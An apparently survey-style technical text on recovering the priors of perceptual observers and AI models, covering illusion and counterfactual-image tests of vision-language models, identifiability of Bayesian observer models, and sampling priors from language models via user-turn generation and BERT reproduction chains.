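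When Watanabe stated the truth about the figures and then asked how they looked, Sonnet still tended to choose the illusory side. With reasoning switched on, it did so in 85% of the answers that named a side, and when the surroundings were reversed, its choices followed them. But for five figures, at least one of the models reported the illusion even in the control drawings. One version of the Ouchi pattern looks still to people, but both models described it as moving or shimmering, which suggests that they recognised the figure and gave the well-known answer.

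Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked which line is *actually* longer. This does not contradict GPT-5's failure, because in these illusions "the same" is both the true answer and the textbook answer. Watanabe's set has no drawing that combines misleading surroundings with a real difference, which is the combination GPT-5 got wrong.

Vo and colleagues also checked vision by training a probe on the vision encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy, but the complete model scored 49.71% because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The model scored only 65.52% when choosing between four and five plain rectangles, where guessing would give 50%. So it counts poorly even when nothing in the image suggests a particular number, and its knowledge of animals lowers its accuracy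 further.

Knowledge held in language is harder to separate from a visual expectation. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, found almost no change, and inferred that the bias starts with vision. But a model that recognises a parrot in the picture can still retrieve a fact learned from text. The control shows that the bias does not require the written name, but it leaves open where the model stores the fact.

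Recognizing the subject does seem to trigger the error. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) flipped pictures from the test by Vo and colleagues and renamed their subjects. Together, the two changes raised accuracy and reduced the number of usual-fact answers in all 14 models, even though flipping a dog doesn't change how many legs it has. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% by removing the backgrounds, but that result is more ambiguous because removing the background can also make the relevant part easier to see.

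Enlarging the relevant part of a picture has mixed effects. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models crops and enlargements of the altered region. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open models or made them worse. The main prompts also mention the usual fact before the question, so some of GPT-5's drop from 78.3% on normal pictures to 46.7% on altered ones may be deference to the prompt.

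The best evidence that language plays a part comes from the training method of Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, which used only sentences but changed how the model answered questions about images. It's less clear that the training weakened the prior itself. Prior and evidence add up in log odds, as in the cat and dog classifiers, so a weaker prior should improve the correct answer's log odds equally with and without the picture. Instead, the gap between the two conditions grew from 10.64 to 18.84, so seeing the picture shifted the answer further than before.

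Vo and colleagues drew new grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. In 43.45% of their answers about that cell, the models gave the number that would fit the pattern, and in 22.44% they gave the correct number. The models couldn't have learned these grids from text, so language can't explain these errors. The picture itself may have created the expectation, or the models may have read the wrong cell, since a neighbouring cell often contains the predicted number.

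### What a wrong answer establishes

Suppose a Bayesian model sees the five-legged dog, and the picture favours five legs over four by 20 to 1. If the model still answers "four", its prior must favour four by more than 20 to 1. Prior odds of 21 to 1 and of a million to 1 would produce the same answer. The test therefore shows the direction of the expectation and a lower limit on its strength, and the researcher must know how strong the evidence was to calculate that limit.

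The answer also covers only two values of one property, since it compares p(x|c) for four-legged and five-legged dogs. It doesn't show how probable three or six legs are under the model, or whether the model expects dogs to be brown.

Adding more values helps, but the pattern can be misleading. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models reported the usual count for 64 to 67% of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36% of those with a part added. A simple explanation is that the evidence differs in strength, because a missing leg might be hidden behind another one, whereas an extra leg is plain to see. The pattern could also mean that models find missing parts less likely than extra ones, but a prior learned from the world should make missing parts more likely, since three-legged dogs are far more common than five-legged dogs.

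The errors also don't quite fit a well-adjusted prior. With such a prior, a warning that some pictures have been altered should make unusual counts much more probable. When Alzahrani and colleagues added this kind of warning, average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

A fixed set of stimuli also misses expectations that nobody thought to test. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, list 1,200 common beliefs, and built their pictures around exceptions to them. Vo and colleagues had o4-mini list well-known animals. This is an efficient way to find expectations that people or models can put into words, but it would probably miss an association between hairlines and trustworthiness.

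### Ten dimensions at five settings each

Cherep and colleagues call a fixed set a bet that the regions of interest lie inside it. The obvious way to make the bet safer is to cover every region. Suppose an image generator has ten sliders, each of which adjusts one feature of a face, such as how broadly it smiles. With five settings per slider, the number of different faces is

5 × 5 × … × 5 = 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

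Showing every combination of ten sliders with five settings each would take 113 days at one face per second, and five settings is already a coarse scale. Three sliders would need only 125 faces.

Choosing a starting face and varying one slider at a time takes far fewer faces, at most 50 for ten sliders with five settings each. But each of these faces differs from the starting face on at most one slider, so if the features are related, the results depend on the starting face.

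Take two features of a face that a model might associate with friendliness: how broadly it smiles and how narrowed its eyes are. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that the model's distribution for friendly faces is normal, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. If the researcher fixes the eyes at some value and varies only the smile, the resulting slice has

centre = 0.8 × eye value

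spread = √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

| What the researcher examines | Centre of the smile distribution | Spread of the smile distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All friendly faces | 0 | 1 |
| Slice with the eyes at −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Slice with the eyes at 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Slice with the eyes at 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Every slice makes the model look more selective about smiles than it is. Two researchers who started from different faces could also disagree about whether the model expects a friendly face to smile broadly or hardly at all, even if both measured their slices correctly.

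The errors are larger for combinations of features. Slices through the average face contain no information about the correlation, so a researcher who treats the features as independent will conclude that a broad smile goes equally well with narrowed and wide-open eyes. In the model's distribution, a face at 1.5 on both features is about 22,000 times as probable as one at 1.5 on the smile and −1.5 on the eyes. (The exponents in the normal density are −1.25 and −11.25, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000.) Cherep and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in practice. Their one-slider-at-a-time tests disagreed most with their sampling method where the sliders were most correlated.

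### Whether a fixed set can recover a prior at all

Cherep and colleagues argue that fixed inputs do not reconstruct a prior, but they accept that dense coverage works when the inputs vary along only a few dimensions. In those cases, a fixed set can recover the whole distribution, provided the researcher knows how the model's answers relate to its probabilities.

For example, a researcher could show a model patches of yellow, orange and green, two at a time, and ask which looks more like a lemon. Suppose the model picks yellow over orange 90% of the time and orange over green 75% of the time. If it picks each colour in proportion to its probability, yellow is nine times as probable as orange, and orange is three times as probable as green. The probabilities are then in the ratio 27:3:1, or about 87%, 10% and 3%, which is a complete distribution over the three colours the researcher chose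 in advance.

The proviso matters because if the model's choices exaggerate its preferences, so that the odds of a choice are the square of the probability ratio, yellow's true share is only about 66%. A finer grid would not correct this error. With the right response rule, the method extends easily to three dimensions. Twenty steps each of hue, saturation and lightness make a manageable 8,000 colours.

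With ten dimensions, someone with enough time could still work through all 9,765,625 faces and recover the distribution at that resolution. So "cannot" is too strong in principle, though it fairly describes what most researchers can do in practice.

Assumptions about the distribution can greatly reduce the number of faces needed. If the distribution is normal, ten averages, ten variances and 45 correlations describe it completely. Researchers could estimate all 65 numbers with a fixed set of at most 1,125 faces, varying the sliders two at a time with 25 combinations for each of the 45 pairs. This set would reveal the correlation of 0.8 that the single slices missed. But it could fail to show that a model rates faces as trustworthy only when they combine a smile, glasses and grey hair, because no face in the set changes three features at once.

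Researchers can also choose faces at random, but the result depends on how narrow the model's concept is. If the faces that fit a concept take up half the range of every slider, about one random face in 1,024 will fit, and a set of 10,000 will contain about ten. If they take up a fifth of every range, only one in 9.8 million will fit, and the same set will almost certainly contain none. If the model gives every face in a set the same low score, the researcher learns very little about which faces would fit.

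Single slices would also work if their starting points followed the model's own distribution. In the example of smiles and eyes, the centres of the slices would then have a variance of 0.64, and adding the variance of 0.36 within each slice gives the true variance of 1. Choosing such starting points in advance requires already knowing the distribution, but a procedure that uses the model's responses to choose the next stimulus can find them as it runs.

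## Whether behaviour can separate a prior from noise and goals

In the five-legged dog example, the lower limit of 20 to 1 on the prior in favour of four legs holds only if both mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly answering "five" is ten times as bad as wrongly answering "four", a prior of just over 2 to 1 will produce the same answer. Noise causes a similar problem, because a small bias towards the expected answer could come from a weak prior or from a clear view of the stimulus.

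Researchers who study human perception have found that behaviour can usually separate a prior from noise and goals if the experiment varies the noise. Some of their results, though, depend on assumptions that neural networks may not meet.

### The Bayesian observer with a loss function

Observers A and B, who judged the tilt of a faint line, each had a prior and a likelihood. A complete Bayesian observer also has a loss function, L(s, ŝ), which gives the cost of answering ŝ when the true stimulus is s. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, write the answer to a noisy measurement x as

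s*(x) = the ŝ that minimises ∫ q(x|s) × q(s) × L(s, ŝ) ds

Here q(s) is the prior and q(x|s) is the likelihood that the observer assumes. The integral adds up the loss from answering ŝ over all possible stimuli, weighting each stimulus by how plausible it is given the measurement.

Suppose an observer gives a line a 45% chance of being at 0 degrees, 25% of being at 10 and 30% of being at 20. The best answer is 0 if every error carries the same penalty, 10 if the penalty grows in proportion to the error, and 8.5 if it grows with the square of the error. All three penalties belong to the family of Lp losses, in which the penalty is the size of the error raised to the power p.

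The formula allows a prior, a likelihood and a loss to compensate for one another. Multiply the prior by a function φ1(s), the likelihood by φ2(s) and the loss by φ3(s), and choose the functions so that

φ1(s) × φ2(s) × φ3(s) = c

for every stimulus s, where c is a positive constant. The whole integral is then c times what it was before. Multiplying the expected cost of every answer by the same number doesn't change which answer is cheapest, so the observer responds to each measurement exactly as before.

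For example, one model has prior odds of 40 to 1 for four legs and equal penalties for both mistakes. Another has prior odds of 4 to 1, but its penalty for calling a four-legged dog five-legged is ten times the penalty for the reverse mistake. Both will answer "five" only when the evidence in a picture favours five legs by more than 40 to 1, so no collection of dog pictures could distinguish them by their answers.

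Acerbi and colleagues leave open the possibility of separating the prior from noise and goals. A researcher can assume a particular form of noise, pay people in a way that imposes a loss function, or measure some of the components in a separate experiment. Each of these limits how a change in one component can be offset by a change in another, but even very simple components can be hard to tell apart.

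### Two observers with the same answers

Observer A's prior and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 10 degrees. For a new observer, C, both are 20 degrees. Each observer's prior is as precise as its measurement, so both observers give the measurement a weight of 0.5. Each posterior is symmetric, so the estimate is the same under any Lp loss.

| | Observer A | Observer C |
|---|---|---|
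| Standard deviation of the prior | 10° | 20° |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 10° | 20° |
| Weight on the measurement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average answer for a line at 20° | 10° | 10° |
| Spread of answers caused by the noise | 5° | 10° |
| Response noise | 8.7° | 0° |
| Total spread of answers | 10° | 10° |

The average answers are identical, but the noise makes C's answers vary twice as much as A's. This difference would be enough to tell them apart if neither observer had response noise, which is error added after the estimate, such as a slip of the hand. But if A has response noise of 8.7 degrees and C has none, A's answers vary as much as C's, because √(5² + 8.7²) is about 10. The two distributions are then the same for every line, and more trials of the same kind would not tell the observers apart.

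Acerbi and colleagues found this confusion in a simulated experiment in which people reproduce time intervals of 494 to 1,200 milliseconds. With 1,000 trials split between two ranges of intervals, the recovered prior tended to be much too narrow, because the analysis could not properly separate sensory noise from motor noise. Using all 1,000 trials on one range helped only slightly. Feedback that encouraged people to aim for the single most probable interval made the recovery considerably worse. Measuring motor noise separately mostly solved the problem, and this design had a 79% chance of giving the most accurate prior of the four designs.

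### Adding a second level of noise

Suppose a researcher lowers the contrast of the lines until the measurement noise doubles for both observers. Both weights fall to 0.2, so the observers' average answers still agree. But the standard deviation of their answers is now 9.5 degrees for A and 8 degrees for C, because the response noise has stayed the same. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand that the noise doubled, since the fall in the weights shows it.

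Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, prove a much more general version of this result. An earlier version of the paper, *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, contrasts the result with the "pessimistic picture" in previous research. The proofs concern people estimating one continuous quantity, such as an angle, under small sensory noise. The prior and the encoding can be any smooth curves, and the loss is an Lp loss.

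The encoding is the easiest part to recover, because a researcher can measure how much the answers to neighbouring stimuli overlap. Without response noise, A gives a higher answer to a line at 30 degrees than to one at 20 degrees in 76% of pairs, and C does so in 64%. The prior doesn't affect these figures because it pulls all the answers inwards without changing their order.

If the researcher knows the loss function, one noise level is enough to recover the prior as well. For squared error, the rule is

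average error = (1/J) × slope of the log prior + slope of (1/J)

where J is again the Fisher information of the encoding. Take an observer with A's prior but noise of only 1 degree. J is then 1 everywhere, and at 20 degrees the slope of the log prior is −20/100, so the average answer is 19.8. Measuring this error at every tilt gives the slope of the log prior everywhere, and therefore the prior. The error is small, however, and pinning it down to a standard error of 0.02 degrees would take about 2,500 trials at that one tilt. In their simulations, Hahn and colleagues recovered the basic shape of a prior from 1,000 trials in total.

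If the researcher assumes the wrong loss function, the recovered prior will be wrong in a predictable way:

recovered prior ∝ true prior × J^((p′ − p)/4)

Here p is the true exponent of the loss and p′ is the one the researcher assumes. Suppose the true prior is flat, the true loss is squared error, and J is four times as high for horizontal lines as for diagonal ones. The assumed loss alone then determines whether the observer seems to expect horizontal lines:

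| Loss the researcher assumes | Recovered probability of horizontal relative to diagonal |
|---|---|
| Every error costs the same | 0.35 |
| p′ = 1 | 0.71 |
| p′ = 2 (correct) | 1 |
| p′ = 4 | 2 |
| p′ = 8 | 8 |

The formula uses −1 as the exponent for the loss in the top row. With one small noise level, all five combinations fit the answers equally well. But if J is the same for every stimulus, the choice of loss doesn't affect the recovered prior.

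Two noise levels are usually enough to identify the prior, the encoding and the loss, because different combinations of them predict different changes in the errors as noise grows. Hahn and colleagues prove that this holds for nearly all models, even with symmetric response noise. In their simulations, going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials. With only one level, even 40,000 trials were not always enough to identify the loss. In 2014, Acerbi and colleagues had also recovered the prior reliably from simulated judgments of speed at two levels of contrast.

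The exceptions are mathematically rare but include a commonly used model. It combines Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus, with a lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In this model, behaviour can't separate the prior from the loss, however many noise levels are tested. Hahn and colleagues suggest changing the mix of stimuli until people adopt a different prior. This resolved the ambiguity in a simulation.

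The proofs also do not cover asymmetric losses. If A's loss is proportional to the size of the error but penalises overshooting three times as much as undershooting, A will lower every answer by about 4.8 degrees. An observer with equal penalties and a prior centred on −9.5 degrees would give the same average answers. When the noise rises to 20 degrees, the reduction becomes 6.0 degrees for A and 7.6 degrees for the other observer, so a second noise level helps tell them apart here too.

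In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off in simulated data between a low prior and a penalty for overshooting. They also simulated an observer for whom larger responses took more effort. For this observer, 45 trials at each of two noise levels constrained the prior and the penalty for effort better than 90 trials at one level. In real data from one person who tried to produce forces of given sizes, the inferred centre of the prior varied greatly with the loss function they assumed.

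### What the human data show

Hahn and colleagues tested their theory on an existing experiment in which people saw a tilted pattern for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds and then reproduced its orientation. Shorter exposures should make the measurement noisier. With 2,000 trials from a single exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst losses generally differed by less than 5, which made the loss hard to identify. With the same number of trials from two very different exposure times, the difference could exceed 20.

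The full set of nearly 10,000 trials favoured a high exponent, such as p = 8, and a nearly flat prior. A researcher who assumed squared error and used only one noise level could have concluded instead that people expect diagonal lines. The encoding was more precise for horizontal and vertical patterns, in line with how common those orientations are in photographs, but the prior hardly favoured them. This complicates the usual example of a well-measured prior in human vision, the expectation that lines are horizontal or vertical. Hahn and colleagues suggest that people's priors had adapted to the experiment's stimuli while their encoding still reflected long experience.

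Data on time intervals fell into the exceptional class. A lognormal prior with Weber's law described people's answers well, but every loss function fitted almost equally well. Simulating the experiment with four noise levels didn't distinguish the loss functions either, as the theory predicts.

All these analyses assume that the person is a Bayesian observer, which a good fit doesn't prove. Someone could learn the best response to each stimulus by trial and error, without learning separately how common the stimuli are and what each mistake costs. To distinguish these possibilities, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, switched people between combinations of priors and costs that call for the same best responses. Such combinations are called metamers, after colours that look identical but are different mixtures of light. A's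 lopsided costs and the prior centred on −9.5 degrees are roughly such a pair, as long as the noise stays at 10.

After a switch, people who have learned the prior and the costs separately have to revise both, so their responses may change for a while, whereas people who have learned only which response works have nothing to revise and should respond as before. Sohn and Jazayeri found evidence of separately learned priors and costs when people reproduced time intervals, but not when they adjusted their movements to rotated visual feedback, although Bayesian models had been the classic explanation of behaviour in both tasks. A prior fitted to behaviour in the movement task may therefore only summarise people's responses, and there is less reason to expect it to predict how they would respond if the costs changed.

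The same kind of switch could be useful with a chat model, since a researcher can state new costs in the prompt.

### Applying the results to neural networks

In some ways a network is a better experimental subject than a person, because a researcher can add precisely measured noise to its inputs, repeat a trial any number of times and start each one afresh. Ma and colleagues point out that a commercial model keeps no memory between calls, so the researcher decides how much of the earlier trials to include. They varied the length of that record and reversed its order. Starting afresh is less dependable with a commercial model than with downloaded weights, because the company may update the model without notice during the experiment.

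A chat model can also reveal its prior over answers when a researcher asks a question without any evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used this to test four open models on 2,765 conflicts between a passage and a picture. For example, a passage might describe a grey sky while the picture shows a blue one. Barua and colleagues measured each model's log odds for the two answers with the question alone, with the passage, with the picture, and with both. If the passage and the picture are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives

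log odds with both = log odds with passage + log odds with picture − log odds with question alone

The subtraction prevents the prior from counting twice. If the log odds for "grey" are 0.5 with the question alone, 2.5 with the passage and −1 with the picture, then with both they should be 2.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, a probability of 73%.

Barua and colleagues varied the reliability of the evidence by blurring the pictures and randomly replacing words in the passages, with six levels of each. Bayes' rule alone explained 48% to 72% of the variation in the models' combined answers. Adding one fitted weight for text and one for pictures raised this to between 69% and 86%. They fitted these weights on examples where at most one source was degraded, and tested them on new examples where both were. The weights worked almost as well as newly fitted ones when the researchers instead blacked out parts of the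 pictures and made the passages less relevant.

That is good evidence that these models combine prior and evidence in an orderly way, but the fitted weights depart from Bayes' rule. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave text only 56 to 68% as much weight as pictures. Qwen3.5-4B also gave the prior from the question alone only 53 to 66% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. A researcher who used Bayes' rule to infer the prior from this model's combined answers would get a weaker prior than the one it gives when asked directly. Barua and colleagues also didn't vary the priors independently of the evidence, so the experiment tests the role of the prior less thoroughly than the role of the text and pictures.

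GPT-5 Mini departs from the ideal in another way. Ma and colleagues found that it judged distances in a maze almost perfectly from text and much worse from images, but when it received both, it gave the image more weight than was optimal.

Some methods used with people fail if a network has no internal noise. With fixed weights and no random sampling, a network should give the same answer each time it sees the same picture. Answers to neighbouring stimuli then don't overlap, and nothing about the encoding can be inferred from their spread. Ma and colleagues note that if the network is also perfectly accurate, its answers show no pull towards a prior, whatever that prior is.

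Adding noise to the stimulus can restore the pull. Hahn and colleagues find that stimulus noise also makes most models identifiable, as long as the encoding is not uniform, but in their simulations it was generally less effective than varying sensory noise.

A researcher can know how much noise is in the input without knowing how much noise the network assumes. Suppose the noise doubles from 10 to 20 degrees, but a network with A's prior still assumes 10. It keeps a weight of 0.5 on the measurement instead of lowering it to 0.2. A researcher who thinks the network has adjusted to the noise will infer a prior with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10. Repeating the experiment at several noise levels would expose the mistake, because the inferred prior would widen each time the noise increased.

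Random sampling from a network's output makes its answers vary. This variation could act like response noise, which a researcher can often reduce or avoid by reading the probabilities directly. It could also express the network's uncertainty. If A and C each drew their answers at random from their posteriors, their answers to a fixed measurement would have standard deviations of 7.1 and 14.1 degrees, respectively. The spread would then distinguish the two observers without a second noise level, but only if the researcher knew that the answers came from the posterior. Direct tests of whether language models update as Bayesians can help justify such assumptions.

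The guarantees for people also don't automatically extend to the experiments an auditor would want to run. Hahn and colleagues expect their theory to extend to several dimensions but prove it for only one, so a face with ten adjustable features is well outside the proven cases. They also exclude models with high-dimensional or discrete hidden variables. Choices between two stimuli require three noise levels instead of two when both stimuli are noisy, and may take more trials. PriorProbe, a different method for separating an observer's prior from their likelihood, samples the two together.

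## Models whose outputs already define a probability over inputs

Inferring a prior from an observer's answers requires assumptions about noise and about how bad each mistake is. These assumptions are unnecessary for models whose ordinary outputs are, or determine, probabilities of inputs. Language models that predict the next token give these probabilities directly, while models that fill in blanks or remove noise from pictures give them less directly. In the best cases, a researcher can also check the recovered prior against the model's training data.

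### Reading and sampling the probability of a text

An autoregressive language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. By the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, even for a text the model would almost never produce. Sampling tokens one at a time from the same probabilities produces each text with that probability, so if "The cat sat" has a probability of 0.0001, about one sample in 10,000 will begin with those words.

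The match depends on the sampling settings. One setting, the temperature T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

Sampling at temperature 0, which picks the most probable output at each step, can give a very misleading picture of a prior. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Picking the most probable result at every toss gives all heads, which suggests that the coin never lands tails. All heads is the most probable sequence of 100 tosses, about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But it will almost certainly never occur, whereas about 8% of runs contain exactly 60 heads, because so many different sequences do.

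### Letting a chat model write the user's turn

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the chat template, the fixed format in which chat models receive conversations. The template puts markers around each message to show whether it comes from the user or the assistant. Normally the software inserts the user's query and then the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. But the model can continue from any point, so if the input stops right after the marker that opens the user's turn, it generates a query. That query is a sample of the inputs that are likely, according to the model, at the start of a conversation.

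*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates training data by having chat models write the user's messages. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, two of Meta's chat models, only the template tokens that mark the start of a user's turn, and let each model write until it ended the message. Each model then answered its own queries in ordinary conversations. The smaller model produced 3 million query-answer pairs in 206 GPU hours, and the larger one produced 1 million in 614. Writing the queries took 2 to 3% of that time.

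More than half of the larger model's queries were requests for information. Creative writing, requests for advice, planning and mathematics came next. Xu and colleagues consider this mix similar to what people ask for in practice. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful.

The queries made good training material. Xu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B, without post-training, on 300,000 filtered pairs from the larger model. On a standard test, judges preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 25.1% of the time after an adjustment for length, compared with 22.9% for Meta's own chat version. The same base model reached only 14.6% after training on WildChat, which contains 652,000 conversations with real users. The answers in the two datasets also differ, so the queries alone may not explain the gap. But because the model trained on real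 users' queries scored lower, usefulness for training is poor evidence of realism.

### Real users, pretraining or post-training

The queries could reflect what real users ask, the pretraining text, or the example conversations used in post-training. The markers suggest post-training, since developers typically introduce them only at that stage.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version and, for each sample, searched the model's 939,000 supervised post-training examples for the closest match. They scored similarity, up to a maximum of 1, with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. One sample reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from the training examples, changing only the wrong options.

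In a separate comparison of 1,000 samples per prompt, the average best score was 0.892 when the prompt included the opening of the user's turn and 0.857 when it contained only the marker that starts any text. The template therefore moves the output towards the post-training data, but it's harder to judge how far because text generated without it already scores 0.857. Barbero and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to reproduce a post-training example if similar examples occurred in its earlier training data, so the contributions of the two stages overlap.

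The size of post-training's effect on the queries is somewhat surprising, because developers can leave the user's words out of the loss, so that the model learns to answer queries but not to predict them. Xu and colleagues note that their method works even then, and suggest that models implicitly memorise the distribution of queries. Barbero and colleagues saw something similar in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but doesn't directly teach the questions. The model reproduced some training questions word for word, and the probability of some had risen from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues do not know what mechanism causes this.

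Sampling from a model without its chat template might reveal what it learned in pretraining. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models neutral openings such as "Actually," without any template, and collected 16,000 texts from each. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. With the template restored, the models often produced only a question about what the user wanted to discuss.

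But these models had all been through post-training, which still affected their texts. When the texts degenerated into repetition, the repeated phrases were often polite formulas such as "let me know". Kwon and Zou also sampled with a cut-off that discards the least probable tokens at each step, which makes rare subjects look even rarer than they are under the model's own probabilities. And a model doesn't necessarily handle a rare subject badly. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, but its scores on legal tests are not necessarily worse than other models' scores.

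Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is a more direct test. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) makes this comparison using open requests such as "Think of a food". In every domain, the post-trained model's choices covered fewer topics and concentrated more heavily on some of them, similar to how lighthouses recurred in post-trained models' stories.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real users with 24 models playing the user in conversations with an assistant. Each model received the goal of a real WildChat user. The researchers sorted the behaviour of real and simulated users into 500 clusters. They then compared how often each cluster occurred, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding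 tasks and 0.020 on writing. The closest general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing.

These models were instructed to act as a user, which differs from continuing from the opening of a user's turn. Still, in a preliminary test on writing, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B came closer to real users than the post-trained version. Overall, the evidence suggests that Magpie's queries mostly reflect what post-training has made likely after a particular marker, and are a poor guide to what people ask.

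*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B never produced a genuine reaction to its answers at a temperature of 0, and it often repeated the question. At a temperature of 1, 22% of its messages were genuine reactions, so the most probable continuation alone did not show much of the distribution. Sampling did not help every model, however. GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 0.1% on the same problems.

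*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests user-turn sampling as an auditing tool, for example to find out what a model has learned about its user's gender. The results depended heavily on the assistant's preceding message and on the first words of the user's turn. An auditor using this method therefore needs to try several contexts.

### Predictions that do not fit together

A masked language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, takes a sentence with a missing token and uses the words on both sides to give a probability for each token that could go there. These are conditional probabilities, p(one token | all the others), so the chain rule can't combine them into the probability of a sentence. There may not even be a single distribution over sentences that is consistent with all of them.

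Suppose a language has only the phrases "hot tea", "cold tea", "hot beer" and "cold beer", and a model has learned these conditional probabilities:

| Visible word | Prediction for the missing word |
|---|---|
| tea | hot 90%, cold 10% |
| beer | hot 10%, cold 90% |
| hot | tea 80%, beer 20% |
| cold | tea 20%, beer 80% |

Each row is reasonable, but no distribution over the four phrases fits all the rows. Changing "beer" to "tea" multiplies the odds of "hot" by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. By Bayes' rule, changing "cold" to "hot" should multiply the odds of "tea" by the same factor, but it multiplies them by only 16. BERT's training doesn't force its predictions to be consistent, because it learns to fill each blank separately.

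A sampler can still produce phrases from these predictions. It starts with any phrase, masks one word, draws a replacement from the model's prediction, and repeats. If it alternates between the two words, the long-run probability of a phrase depends on which word was replaced last. For "hot tea", that probability is 45% just after the first word is replaced and 40% just after the second.

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) avoids choosing an order by masking a randomly chosen word at each step. In the example, this gives "hot tea" a probability of 42.5%. The method resembles the game of Telephone, in which people's expectations gradually reshape a message as they pass it on.

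For sentences of a given length, the random sampler has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting point, as does any finite Markov chain with the following two properties. The chain can eventually get from any sentence to any other, because BERT gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability. It also cannot get locked into a cycle, because it can draw the same token again and stay where it is. Yamakoshi and colleagues also cite a theorem, from work on generative stochastic networks, that this distribution approaches the true distribution of sentences as the model's conditional predictions approach the true ones.

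The distribution is unique only for a given way of choosing which word to mask. If the sampler masked the first word three times as often as the second, "hot tea" would settle at 43.75% instead of 42.5%. If BERT's predictions were compatible, all these samplers would give the same distribution, so the choice of sampler matters only to the extent that the predictions conflict. Yamakoshi and colleagues cite earlier work on simpler networks of this type in which the conflicts were usually negligible.

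BERT's chains can settle very slowly. Once a chain reaches "Papua New Guinea", any two of the words make the third nearly certain, so changing one word at a time rarely leads to a different phrase. In some chains the sentence stayed the same for 5,000 epochs, where an epoch is as many steps as the sentence has tokens. The researchers therefore masked the entire sentence and restarted the chain with probability 0.001 per epoch. Restarting adds some sentences sampled before the chain has settled again. But a chain that settles within ten epochs would spend only about 1% of its time settling, so the effect should be small unless settling is slow.

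### Comparing BERT's sentences with its training text

BERT is a particularly useful test case because its training text, Wikipedia and BookCorpus, is public. Yamakoshi and colleagues could therefore compare the prior they recovered with the sentences BERT was trained on.

They used the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, discarded the first 1,000 epochs of each chain, and kept one sentence every 500 epochs, for a total of 5,000 sentences of 11 tokens each. They collected another 5,000 with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, an earlier method that uses the same predictions to propose changes but accepts or rejects each change based on a score for the whole sentence. The score adds up how well each word fits the others.

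They ranked words by frequency in each set and in the training text. The rank correlation with the training text was 0.75 for the random sampler and 0.48 for Metropolis–Hastings. For words that occurred more than ten times, the correlations rose to 0.83 and 0.65. Even a perfect sampler would not reach a correlation of 1 with 5,000 sentences, because the ranks of rare words depend partly on chance.

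Both methods used the same BERT model, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.48 must come from the sampling procedure. An auditor who used only Metropolis–Hastings could easily have blamed BERT for errors that the procedure introduced, such as an excess of names like Nina and Jones. The remaining mismatch could come from BERT, from conflicts between its predictions, or from the limited sample.

Word frequencies are also a lenient test, since shuffled training text would match them perfectly. The grammatical comparisons are more demanding. The random sampler's sentences contained slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. They also had too many noun constructions such as "Bill, my brother". Related words stood slightly closer together than in the training text, which suggests that BERT's prior favours simpler sentences.

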